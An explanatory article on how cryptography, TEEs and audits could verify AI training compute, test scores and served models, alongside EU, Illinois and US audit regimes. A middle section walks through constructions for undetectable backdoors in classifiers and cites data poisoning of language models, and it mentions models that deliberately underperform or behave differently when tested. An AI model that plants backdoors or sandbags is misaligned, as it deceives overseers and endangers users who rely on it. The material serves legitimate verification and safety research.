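Regulators may want to know how much computation a developer used, even if they never see the data. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report their own totals. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to check those reports. They have published a design and cost estimates but haven't built the system.

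It would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training step, and keeps all three secret.
2. At every step, its GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer and add the results to a chain.
3. A device under the auditor's control hashes the traffic between servers, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
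4. Once the developer can no longer change the chain, the auditor picks a step and some values at random. The developer repeats the step and proves that the chosen values are correct.

Each proof also adds the step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is below the declared limit.

Checking a random sample of a table's entries takes much less computation than a complete proof. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries will miss all the wrong ones with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰. But if just one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same check will miss them all 63% of the time. That may be good enough for counting operations, since hiding a large amount of computation would probably change many values. It is weaker protection against someone who makes a small, deliberate change to the weights.

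Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a developer would spend an extra $2 million to $10 million during a $100 million training run of a model with 405 billion weights. Most of this would pay for making the GPUs produce exactly the same bits when they repeat a step. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times.

They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, but they list 13 open problems. Three are critical:

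- Software for the attention calculation must give repeatable results without slowing down too much. At present, repeatability slows its backward pass by 23% to 82%, depending on the length of the text.
- The auditor needs a standard way to match network traffic to the values in the computation.
- Somebody has to produce a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass at a useful scale. They consider this the riskiest problem, and failure could force them to redesign the protocol.

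They write that nobody has proved a backward pass for a model with at least a million weights. Kaizen and VeriLoRA have done so after converting the numbers to integers. The claim can therefore be true only of proofs of a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, which this design requires.

The design also doesn't yet cover runs spread across several data centres, mixture-of-experts models, or reinforcement learning after the initial training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are becoming more important at the frontier. A regulator would also need to know that the starting weights were untrained, because the running total would leave out any training done earlier elsewhere. Requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a public random seed would prevent this, but it would not reveal a separate run that the developer never declared.

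### What a commitment to the data can show

Developers usually commit to a dataset with a Merkle tree, the same kind of hash tree that a drug database's publisher could use for its pages. For a small example, take four notes with the hashes 14, 27, 53 and 81. To combine two neighbouring values, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits:

- 14 and 27 give 42 + 189 = 231, so 31.
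- 53 and 81 give 159 + 567 = 726, so 26.
- 31 and 26 give 93 + 182 = 275, so the root is 75.

The developer publishes 75. To prove later that the second note is in the set, it shows the note and the values 14 and 26. A verifier hashes the note to get 27, combines it with 14 to get 31, combines that with 26 to get 75, and accepts. If the developer showed an altered note with the hash 28, the result would be 96, and the check would fail. Forging a match is easy with two-digit numbers but infeasible with a real hash function.

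The developer can also prove that a note is absent, because the hashes are in increasing order. Suppose a patient's note has the hash 40. The developer shows that 27 and 53 are in the second and third positions, which leaves no place for 40 between them. It must also prove that the whole list is in order, because otherwise it could have put 40 at the end. The proof rules out only an exact copy, since changing even one comma in the note before adding it to the set would give it a different hash.

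Now suppose the developer trains on the four notes and the patient's note, but leaves the patient's note out of the tree. The root is still 75. The developer can correctly prove that the four notes are in the committed set and that the patient's note isn't, even though the model was trained on all five.

To rule this out, the developer has to prove the entire training computation. The proof must start from weights with no earlier training, take every batch from the tree, and end at the commitment that the provider uses when it answers the clinic. If the developer added a training step on the fifth note, the next proof would start from weights that didn't match the final weights in the previous proof.

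A proof of training is much less useful if it leaves out the start of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on the approved set. A proof that covers only the second stage would be valid but wouldn't reveal the first. Proofs of fine-tuning have the same limit, because they start from a base model that somebody else trained. The clinic's developer could prove that it fine-tuned the model on the 200,000 notes, but not that the base model was never trained on other patients' records.

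Proving an entire training run is far too expensive today. If VeriLoRA's thousandfold overhead applied to a $100 million training run, the proof would cost about $100 billion. Even with a complete proof, the developer could use excluded records indirectly by training another model on them, having it write new notes, and putting those notes in the committed set.

Testing the finished model for traces of a note is no substitute. An unusually low loss on the note suggests that the model has memorised it, and Liang and colleagues can prove what the loss is without revealing the weights. But Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a developer used a particular record.

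### Whether the data are genuine

In the scheme by Akgül and colleagues, each entry in the tree covers a training example together with its source, its licence and how the developer processed it. The developer can therefore prove that every example it used was labelled with an approved licence, or that no more than a set number were labelled as medical, but not that the labels are correct. If an employee marks scraped medical notes as "consented", the licence proof will still pass, and if the employee marks them as "general", they won't count towards the medical limit. Mistakes are likely even without fraud. The Data Provenance Initiative found licensing and attribution problems in many widely used datasets.

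Hospitals could sign the notes before handing them over, so that the developer couldn't invent or change notes. The clinic would then have to trust the hospitals. A hospital's signature shows that it supplied the note, but the patient may never have consented, and the doctor may have recorded the wrong allergy.

A poisoned document, written to make the model misbehave, can be included in the tree like any other. Sharif cites a 2025 finding that about 250 such documents can compromise a language model, regardless of the size of the model or its dataset. If an auditor read 10,000 documents at random from a dataset of a billion, the chance of seeing any of the 250 would be about 1 in 400, and the auditor would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

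## Can cryptography show that a model is safe?

An auditor who can't find the poisoned documents in a dataset can still test the finished model. Suppose the clinic's developer reports that its model left out an allergy in 2 of 1,000 test notes. Cryptography can show that a particular set of weights got that score on those notes, but not that the notes resemble the clinic's, that missing allergies are the right thing to count, or that two omissions in a thousand are acceptable.

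### Proving a test score

A developer can commit to its model's weights and prove their score on a test, as in the scheme by Liang and colleagues. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes two ways to publish the result. The developer can release a proof of each answer, or one further proof that reveals only the final score. When the clinic later receives a summary, it can demand a proof that the same weights produced it.

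The developer can then neither invent a score nor test one model and serve another. It still has to decide how much to publish, because competitors could use a full set of answers to train a copy of the model, while outsiders could use it to find problems that the overall score doesn't show, such as a face recognition system working best on white men.

Proving one output took 0.3 seconds for a small network that reads handwritten digits. It took 2,781 seconds for a language model with 250,000 weights, so a test of 500 questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days. FlashProve handles a model 1.6 million times larger at 110 tokens a second, so it could prove a test of 500 prompts of 1,024 tokens each in about 78 minutes. Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave a test of that size unproved.

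Audits can also cover the training data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) tried such audits on small image classifiers and a film recommender, using ZkAudit, their system for proving how a model was trained.

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly the recommender ranks a given item, to within 5 or 1 percentage points | $0.42 or $10.59 |
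| Copyright | That no training image is too similar to the rightsholder's | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations would change with different inputs or settings | $8,456 |

The counterfactual audit costs the most because the developer has to prove the training twice. The copyright audit is possible only because the auditor measures numerical similarity instead of determining whether the developer copied a picture, and a court might not accept that measure. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture.

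### Testing inside a TEE

A developer that runs the test itself sees the questions and can train its next model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A TEE lets an auditor test the model without showing the developer the questions or seeing the weights.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each side encrypts its files to a key held inside the TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, along with hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. Another TEE later serves the model to users, and it loads weights only if their hash matches the published one.

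One test ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Much of that gap comes from running the model on a CPU, which cost $2.61 even without the enclave. The 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, while the 16-bit model on the GPU answered 58.9%, partly because of other differences in the set-up. An audit of a compressed model is therefore weak evidence about the full model.

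GPUs with a confidential mode avoid most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, using an Intel TDX machine and an H100. Hashing and signing added 0.9% to 11.2% to the running time. The higher figures come from tests where the questions stayed on an unprotected disk, so the TEE had to hash each one as it read it. The baseline used the same confidential hardware, so these figures exclude the slowdown from confidential mode itself.

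*Attestable Audit* (2026) also uses the hash of the weights to link the model being served to a score, such as one for how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in a document.

Trask and colleagues tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this way in a pilot published in November 2026. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the answers. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but not how the model performed.

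Their design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Google could not rewrite all of Gemini's software to meet this rule, and AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company whose model it was testing. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now hold such tests back more than computing costs do.

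Zero-knowledge proofs are still useful for occasional audits whose evidence must not depend on hardware, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for this purpose. Auditors can also use them to test safety directly. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the auditor's challenge can be a safety check instead of a measure of how well the model predicts text.

### What a verified score leaves open

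A developer can run a test correctly many times and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one leading lab tried 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard before publishing the top scorer. If 27 variants would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, luck alone would raise the best score on a 500-question test to about 84%, and a proof of that score would still be valid. If the auditor keeps the questions secret and logs every attempt, outsiders can at least see how many attempts the developer made.

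A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform in evaluations. A TEE hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them. If benchmark notes are tidier than real ones, a model could summarise carefully only when the notes are tidy. Every proof would still verify, because the weights and their hash would be the same in both cases. Testing on real notes from the clinic would make the test harder to recognise.

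Even if the model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen notes, its true error rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a clinic with 100 summaries a day would see an error about every three days. The estimate also assumes that future notes resemble the test notes, an assumption that fails if somebody writes a note to make the model misbehave.

### A signature check inside a classifier

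Suppose the clinic also uses a classifier that labels photographs of moles as suspicious or harmless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that would let the classifier's developer get either label for any photograph by changing it slightly. No feasible test could find a photograph that reveals the backdoor.

A toy version uses a checksum. The classifier divides a photograph's pixel values into four groups and checks whether each group's sum is odd or even. The developer picks a secret pattern, such as odd, even, odd, odd. If a photograph matches the pattern, the classifier gives the developer's chosen label, and otherwise it works normally. The developer can make any photograph match by changing at most four pixel values by one each. A random photograph has a 1 in 16 chance of matching by accident, but with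 128 groups the chance falls to 1 in 2¹²⁸.

Anyone who reads the weights can find this pattern, and anyone who sees enough altered photographs can work it out. A digital signature solves both problems for the developer:

1. The developer generates a private key and a public key. It builds a signature check that uses the public key into the network, alongside the original classifier.
2. The network treats most of the photograph as a message and the last binary digits of certain pixel values as a possible signature.
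3. If the signature is valid for that message, the network gives the developer's chosen label. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's label.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the developer signs the message with the private key and writes the signature into those last digits.

A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so writing it into a colour photograph changes at most 512 values, each by one step of brightness out of 256. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so nobody would see the difference.

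An auditor would have to forge a signature to find a photograph on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Neither the weights nor earlier altered photographs would help, because the weights contain only the public key and each signature fits only its own message. The result holds for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

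But an auditor who reads the weights may notice the signature check and so learn that the model has a backdoor, even without being able to trigger it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore call this version black-box undetectable, meaning that it is hidden from anyone who can only send inputs and look at outputs. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, so the clinic too can only send inputs and look at outputs. The provider could prove that every answer and test score came from the committed weights even if those weights contained the backdoor.

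### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

For some simple networks, even an auditor with all the weights and the training data can't detect a backdoor. This stronger, white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer that starts from random numbers. In one version, the network takes the cosine of many random combinations of the pixel values, adds up the results using trained weights, and outputs "suspicious" if the total is positive.

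The developer chooses the random numbers so that adding a secret pattern to the photograph shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if two waves contribute 0.8 and −0.3, their total is 0.5. With the pattern added, they contribute −0.8 and 0.3, so the total becomes −0.5 and the label changes. Distinguishing the developer's numbers from numbers generated honestly at random is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which also underlie some commitment schemes. Another version, for a different type of network, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates.

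The cosine version has two weaknesses as an attack. The secret pattern is the same for every photograph, so anyone who has one photograph before and after the change can find it by subtracting one from the other. The secret also gives the developer no real advantage, because an attacker without it can efficiently find alterations that work even better, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

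Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a different kind of backdoor for deeper networks. It does give the developer an advantage, the ability to find two very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Honest and backdoored training produce nearly the same distribution of weights, so no one can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that keep differences between inputs within certain bounds.

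Undetectable backdoors are harder to plant in language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) works with pre-trained image classifiers. It also describes a white-box method for language models, but that method depends on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites a more direct construction. Nobody can feasibly find its trigger, even with the weights, but someone inspecting the weights may still be able to tell that a backdoor exists. For the clinic's language model, a backdoor whose trigger no test can feasibly find is therefore a more realistic worry than one that also leaves the weights looking clean.

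The worry is mainly about the developer. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has less power. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training to learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training also fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and defender could both train a model to learn a simple secret rule, but neither could do so with a cryptographic one. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger and may not have any until after an attack.

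### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes get correct answers from a backdoored model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Suppose a model should return the last two digits of 3*x* for any number *x*. It is right on most inputs, but for 7 it returns 90 instead of 21. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 45, and asks the model about 7 + 45 = 52 and about 45. The model returns 56 and 35, and the user subtracts to get the correct answer, 56 − 35 = 21.

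The developer could corrupt the answer for 7 but couldn't predict that the user would ask about 52 and 45. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, one attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several attempts fails far less often. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that related methods work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain other rules, including shallow decision trees. No known rule of this kind would let the clinic work out the right summary of one note from the summaries of random others.

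Further training by the clinic may not erase a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a developer can rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original and is only moderately larger.

A proof of training could rule out the signature check if it showed that a standard algorithm had produced the weights from a standard architecture. It would not detect the cosine backdoor, because the developer runs the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent that tampering, the client would have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with other parties. Even then, the method suits only a client that dictates the algorithm and the data. The clinic hires a developer for its expertise, and a developer that chooses the data can produce a harmful model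 with a correct training run.

### Properties that a proof can cover

Some guarantees hold for every input, including untested ones. For example, a model might read a patient's blood pressure and return a risk score between 0 and 1. The provider could run it on the 21 whole-number readings within 10 points of the patient's and report the average score. If the patient's reading changes by one point, 20 of the 21 scores stay the same, so the average changes by at most 1/21, or about 0.048.

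This holds for any weights, so a backdoor can't turn a one-point change into a very different score. The provider only has to prove that it ran the model 21 times and took the average. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and they warn that a developer who knows the width of the average can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

But a stable score can be wrong. A malicious developer could make the model return 0 for every reading from 180 to 220. The average would then be 0 at 200 and at slightly higher or lower readings, although the patient is in danger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the same objection to averaging as a defence against backdoors.

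A useful narrow rule for the clinic's summaries is that every drug and dose in the summary must also appear together in the note. A short program can check this. The clinic has both texts, so it can run the program on every summary without needing a proof or trusting the model. The program would catch an invented dose even if the model were backdoored.

The rule still lets dangerous summaries through. If the note says "stop warfarin 5 mg" and the summary says "warfarin 5 mg daily", the drug and dose match. The clinic could add a rule about stopped drugs, but a summary could still leave out a drug altogether. Requiring the summary to list every drug could make the list so long that the doctor misses the urgent one. Each rule prevents errors, but somebody with medical knowledge has to decide which rules are needed and when there are enough.

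No list of such rules could fully define safety, because whether an answer is safe also depends on facts outside the request and the reply. Knowing the maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse and dangerous for someone planning an overdose, yet both may send the same question and get the same answer. A rule based only on the request and the reply has to treat both cases alike. Adding the user's profession to the input would help only if someone had verified it.

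## Which tasks still need an institution?

An app can check the signature on a nurse's licence, but a licensing board first has to find out whether the nurse is qualified. Every guarantee the clinic gets from cryptography depends somewhere on work like this by people and organisations. Better technology could take over some of this work, but not all of it.

| Task | Could better technology take it over? | Can several parties share it? |
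|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to prove | No | Yes, but they must settle on one answer |
| Choosing evaluation tests | No | Yes, each can add tests |
| Vouching for facts about the world | No | Yes, if the witnesses are independent |
| Showing that no undeclared system exists | No | Yes, one discovery is enough |
| Giving redress | Only in simple cases | In part, since somebody needs the last word |
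| Reading the code | Largely | Yes, one good reader may be enough |
| Publishing and defending the reference value | Partly | Yes, by requiring several signatures |
| Watching transparency logs | Largely | Yes, one alert watcher may be enough |
| Making chips and guarding their keys | Yes, at a high price | For integrity more than for confidentiality |

### Tasks that will remain

Suppose some of the clinic's doctors want every summary to list all drugs, while others want summaries short enough to read in an emergency. A proof can enforce either rule but can't show which one the clinic should adopt. AI could help write the rule in formal language, but somebody with authority has to accept it. A committee of doctors and patients could make that decision.

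Choosing tests is easier to share among auditors because their tests can be combined. If five auditors each contribute a set of secret questions, a fault goes undetected only if all five sets miss it. This is "1 of N" on Buterin's scale, provided that at least one auditor thinks of the right question. The auditors still have to agree on a passing score.

A witness has to confirm facts about the world, because a signature shows only who vouched for them. Several witnesses can share this task. For example, two doctors can independently examine the same patient and sign separate notes.

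A proof covers only the computation that somebody presents for checking. A developer could prove every step of one training run and carry out another in a different building. Inspectors, electricity records, chip sales records and employees who report wrongdoing could each expose the second run without relying on the others. If investigators find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

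If a wrong dose harms a patient, a proof may help show which firm's computation failed. Software can impose simple penalties, such as the deposit that a careless verifier loses in *VeriLLM*. Compensation is harder, because somebody has to establish the injury, its cause and the amount owed. Appeals courts and insurers can share this work, but the patient gets paid only if an institution can make a final ruling and enforce it.

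### Tasks that technology can shrink

FlashProve used formal verification for its protocol, and this method could replace much of the work of reading code. The reader's main remaining task would be to judge whether the developers proved the right statement.

Anyone can recompute a reference value if the build is reproducible, but someone must still announce which program is approved, withdraw it when a flaw appears, and resist pressure to approve a bad replacement. Several organisations can share these tasks. Suppose the clinic's software accepts a reference value only if three of five organisations have signed it, and each organisation has a 2% chance of losing control of its key in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three keys that year is about 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000. The losses would not be independent if all five organisations kept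 their keys in the same product, because one flaw in it could expose every key.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the clinic no longer has to trust the provider's chips for integrity. Homomorphic encryption does the same for confidentiality but requires much more computation. In both cases, the clinic must still trust its own computer, which checks the proof or holds the key. The clinic could check each proof on two computers with chips from different makers and accept it only if both agree, but as with attested servers, a second machine does not improve confidentiality.

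### The precedent of web certificates

The web has already spread one institutional task over many parties. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the bank's public key. Browsers accept many authorities, and for years any of them could vouch for almost any website without the owner's knowledge. Users therefore had to trust every authority, which is "N of N" on Buterin's scale. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran.

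Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which works roughly like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects certificates that lack these promises. Chrome requires them from at least two log operators.
4. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates they never requested.
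5. If an authority misbehaves, browser makers can stop accepting its certificates.

An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it needs the help of two log operators to get Chrome to accept the certificate while hiding it from everyone else. If the certificate is logged, one alert watcher can expose it.

In 2025, nobody watching the certificate logs was alert enough to promptly catch that an authority called Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. *Another Sleeping Giant*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, criticises the failure to act on a certificate that stayed valid for months. The repeated issuance suggests an accident, but nobody can tell afterwards how such a certificate was used. The post adds that attackers can search the same logs for authorities with a record of mistakes.

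A similar delay would harm the clinic. Suppose a provider logs a program that copies notes, and the clinic sends 100 notes a day. The provider would have about 100 notes if somebody raised the alarm after one day, and about 12,000 if it took four months.

Watching a log is also harder for AI services than for websites. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one immediately. A clinic that sees a new measurement in its provider's log can't tell whether the program is safe until somebody has read the code.

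The clinic also lacks the browser makers' power to enforce the rules. Browser makers could impose Certificate Transparency because a website that major browsers reject loses most of its visitors, but a provider would lose little business if one clinic left. A national health service or a phone maker could refuse to connect to any software that isn't logged. It would then decide which providers its users can reach, much as browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust.

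### Audits under the White House accord

Governments and companies are also setting up more traditional audits. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed a two-page White House accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

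On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

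At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography pose no immediate, widespread threat. Cryptography depends on institutions for such judgements because somebody has to decide when a hash function or commitment scheme is no longer safe to use. Several expert groups can share that job, and the clinic can act on the first credible warning.

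### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further and made independent safety audits of frontier models compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the state's law the first to do so. From 2028, developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year.

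The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between auditor and developer and forbids making the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework on the required topics and followed it. Like a cryptographic proof, the audit can show that the developer followed a declared rule, but the rule may be weak because the developer writes the framework.

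The developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends the same version to the state. The public therefore has to trust the auditor about anything the developer removed.

The Act offers little redress to a clinic. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it covers. A harmed patient would have to rely on other laws, which the Act leaves in force.

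Developers may also struggle to find auditors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience or independence. If two or three firms end up auditing every large developer, each will be hard to replace.

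Legislators have also considered who should check the auditors. A bill before the California Senate Judiciary Committee proposed a state website where AI auditors could enrol and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. A New York bill from May 2026 would have third parties verify developers' compliance with safety and transparency rules (New York State Senate, 2026).

### The European Commission's evaluations

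The European Commission can examine models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. When it checks an expert's independence, it looks at contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary grounds to believe the provider broke the law.

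The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before the Commission requests access.

### Cryptographic evidence under these rules

None of these arrangements requires cryptographic evidence. The Illinois Act and the EU's articles on evaluations don't mention proofs, commitments or attestation, and neither do the accord's four layers as Mascellino summarises them. The closest provision is in the Illinois Act, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format makes the claims easier to collect and compare, but it doesn't show whether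 they are true.

The rules could still accommodate such evidence. Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which could come to include checking proofs. The Commission can specify the technical means a provider uses to give access, but it would probably not accept a zero-knowledge proof instead of the weights, since it has the power to demand the weights.

Cryptography would be more useful for three gaps that access alone doesn't close:

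- **The served model.** The provider may serve clinics different weights from the ones that the Commission tested. A published commitment to the tested weights would let clinics check, through proofs or attestation.
- **The test questions.** The Commission can order a provider to disable logs that would record an evaluation, but it then has to trust the provider to obey. A TEE that runs inspected code would give the evaluators some evidence that the questions stayed secret.
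- **The redacted report.** An Illinois developer could, at almost no cost, publish a hash tree of the auditor's full report, with a random string added to each paragraph. If a court later ordered it to reveal one paragraph, anyone could check that the text hadn't changed since the audit.

### Verification between rival states

The same problem is harder for states that distrust each other, because they may not accept any common auditor or court. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which AI agreements such states could verify. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training over many small data centres and that treaties might cover secret military uses.

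They concluded that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. States can't yet verify rules about what data centres may compute, but could within five years if they make a serious effort. Even then, verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons would probably be limited.

Their proposal for data centres combines cryptography with physical inspection:

1. Hardware in the inspected state's data centre produces commitments to the code, data and weights that it uses.
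2. The two states build and guard a neutral data centre together.
3. The inspected state loads the actual files there, and the commitments show that they are the files it used.
4. The other state runs secret tests on the files. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments can come from the confidential-computing features of existing AI chips or from new devices that record network traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that the states have evidence from two different kinds of hardware. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how costly and difficult it would be to install the network devices at scale.

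Most of what the plan needs beyond cryptography is physical or political. Inspectors have to examine the hardware in every relevant data centre and keep monitoring it, because a commitment is useless if some traffic bypasses the device that makes it. Finding data centres that a state hasn't declared requires satellite images and intelligence services. The neutral site needs security against both states. And governments must want an agreement enough to pay for all this and let foreign inspectors in.

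Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could destroy a sample, but this is likely to catch only widespread tampering. If they could reliably examine 500 chips chosen at random from a batch of 100,000, they would have a 99% chance of finding an altered chip if 1% of the batch had been altered, but only a 0.5% chance if a single chip had been. The network devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could jointly make the chips for them in an older type of factory.

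The secret tests raise a similar difficulty, because a state could use a "safety test" to extract its rival's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose meta-evaluations, which check that private test code does what its owner declares. Somebody must still decide whether those checks are good enough, but both states can examine them, so neither has to accept the other's word.

### Does trust disappear or move?

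Several posts on Unmitigated Risk argue that evidence should replace institutional promises. *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* classes vendors' promises, documentation and marketing as claims rather than evidence. *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises* applies the argument to a certificate authority, which would produce verifiable evidence of what its software did.

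Traditionally, an authority publishes a policy and promises to follow it, and an auditor examines a sample of its work. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* discusses a design in which a measured program applies the policy to each decision, and a hash of the policy accompanies the evidence. A program that works correctly applies the policy every time, while sampling can miss rare errors. If an authority makes one bad decision in a million and an auditor examines 100 decisions, the auditor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a bad one.

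The opposing view is that such systems mainly move trust to fewer and less visible parties. With attestation, for example, the clinic depends less on its provider's administrators and more on chip makers and firmware developers it has never dealt with. Whoever checks the evidence may not be independent either, as when Intel's own service checks reports from Intel's chips. The attestation incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed that these remaining assumptions can fail.

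Moving trust can still reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 providers has a 1% chance per year of an insider exposing its clinics' notes. On average, ten providers have a leak each year. Now suppose they all adopt one maker's chips, which stop the insiders but have a 0.1% chance per year of a flaw that exposes the notes at all 1,000 providers at once. The average falls to one provider a year, and each clinic's risk falls to a tenth of what it was. A clinic might welcome this change, but a health ministry might prefer several chip makers, even if each were somewhat less secure, so that one flaw would not expose every provider.

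Some cryptographic tools do more than move trust from one organisation to another. When the clinic recomputes a hash, no new organisation replaces the one it used to trust. A zero-knowledge proof for a model with public weights comes close to this. Attestation mostly moves trust to the chip maker, whose signature is the evidence.

The change also affects how the clinic can seek compensation for a leak. The clinic has a contract with its provider but usually none with the chip maker, and AMD has said that its protection does not cover physical attacks. The clinic could ask for a contract that makes the provider liable for a leak even when the chip's protection failed. The provider would then have a reason to choose its chips carefully and to seek similar terms from their maker.
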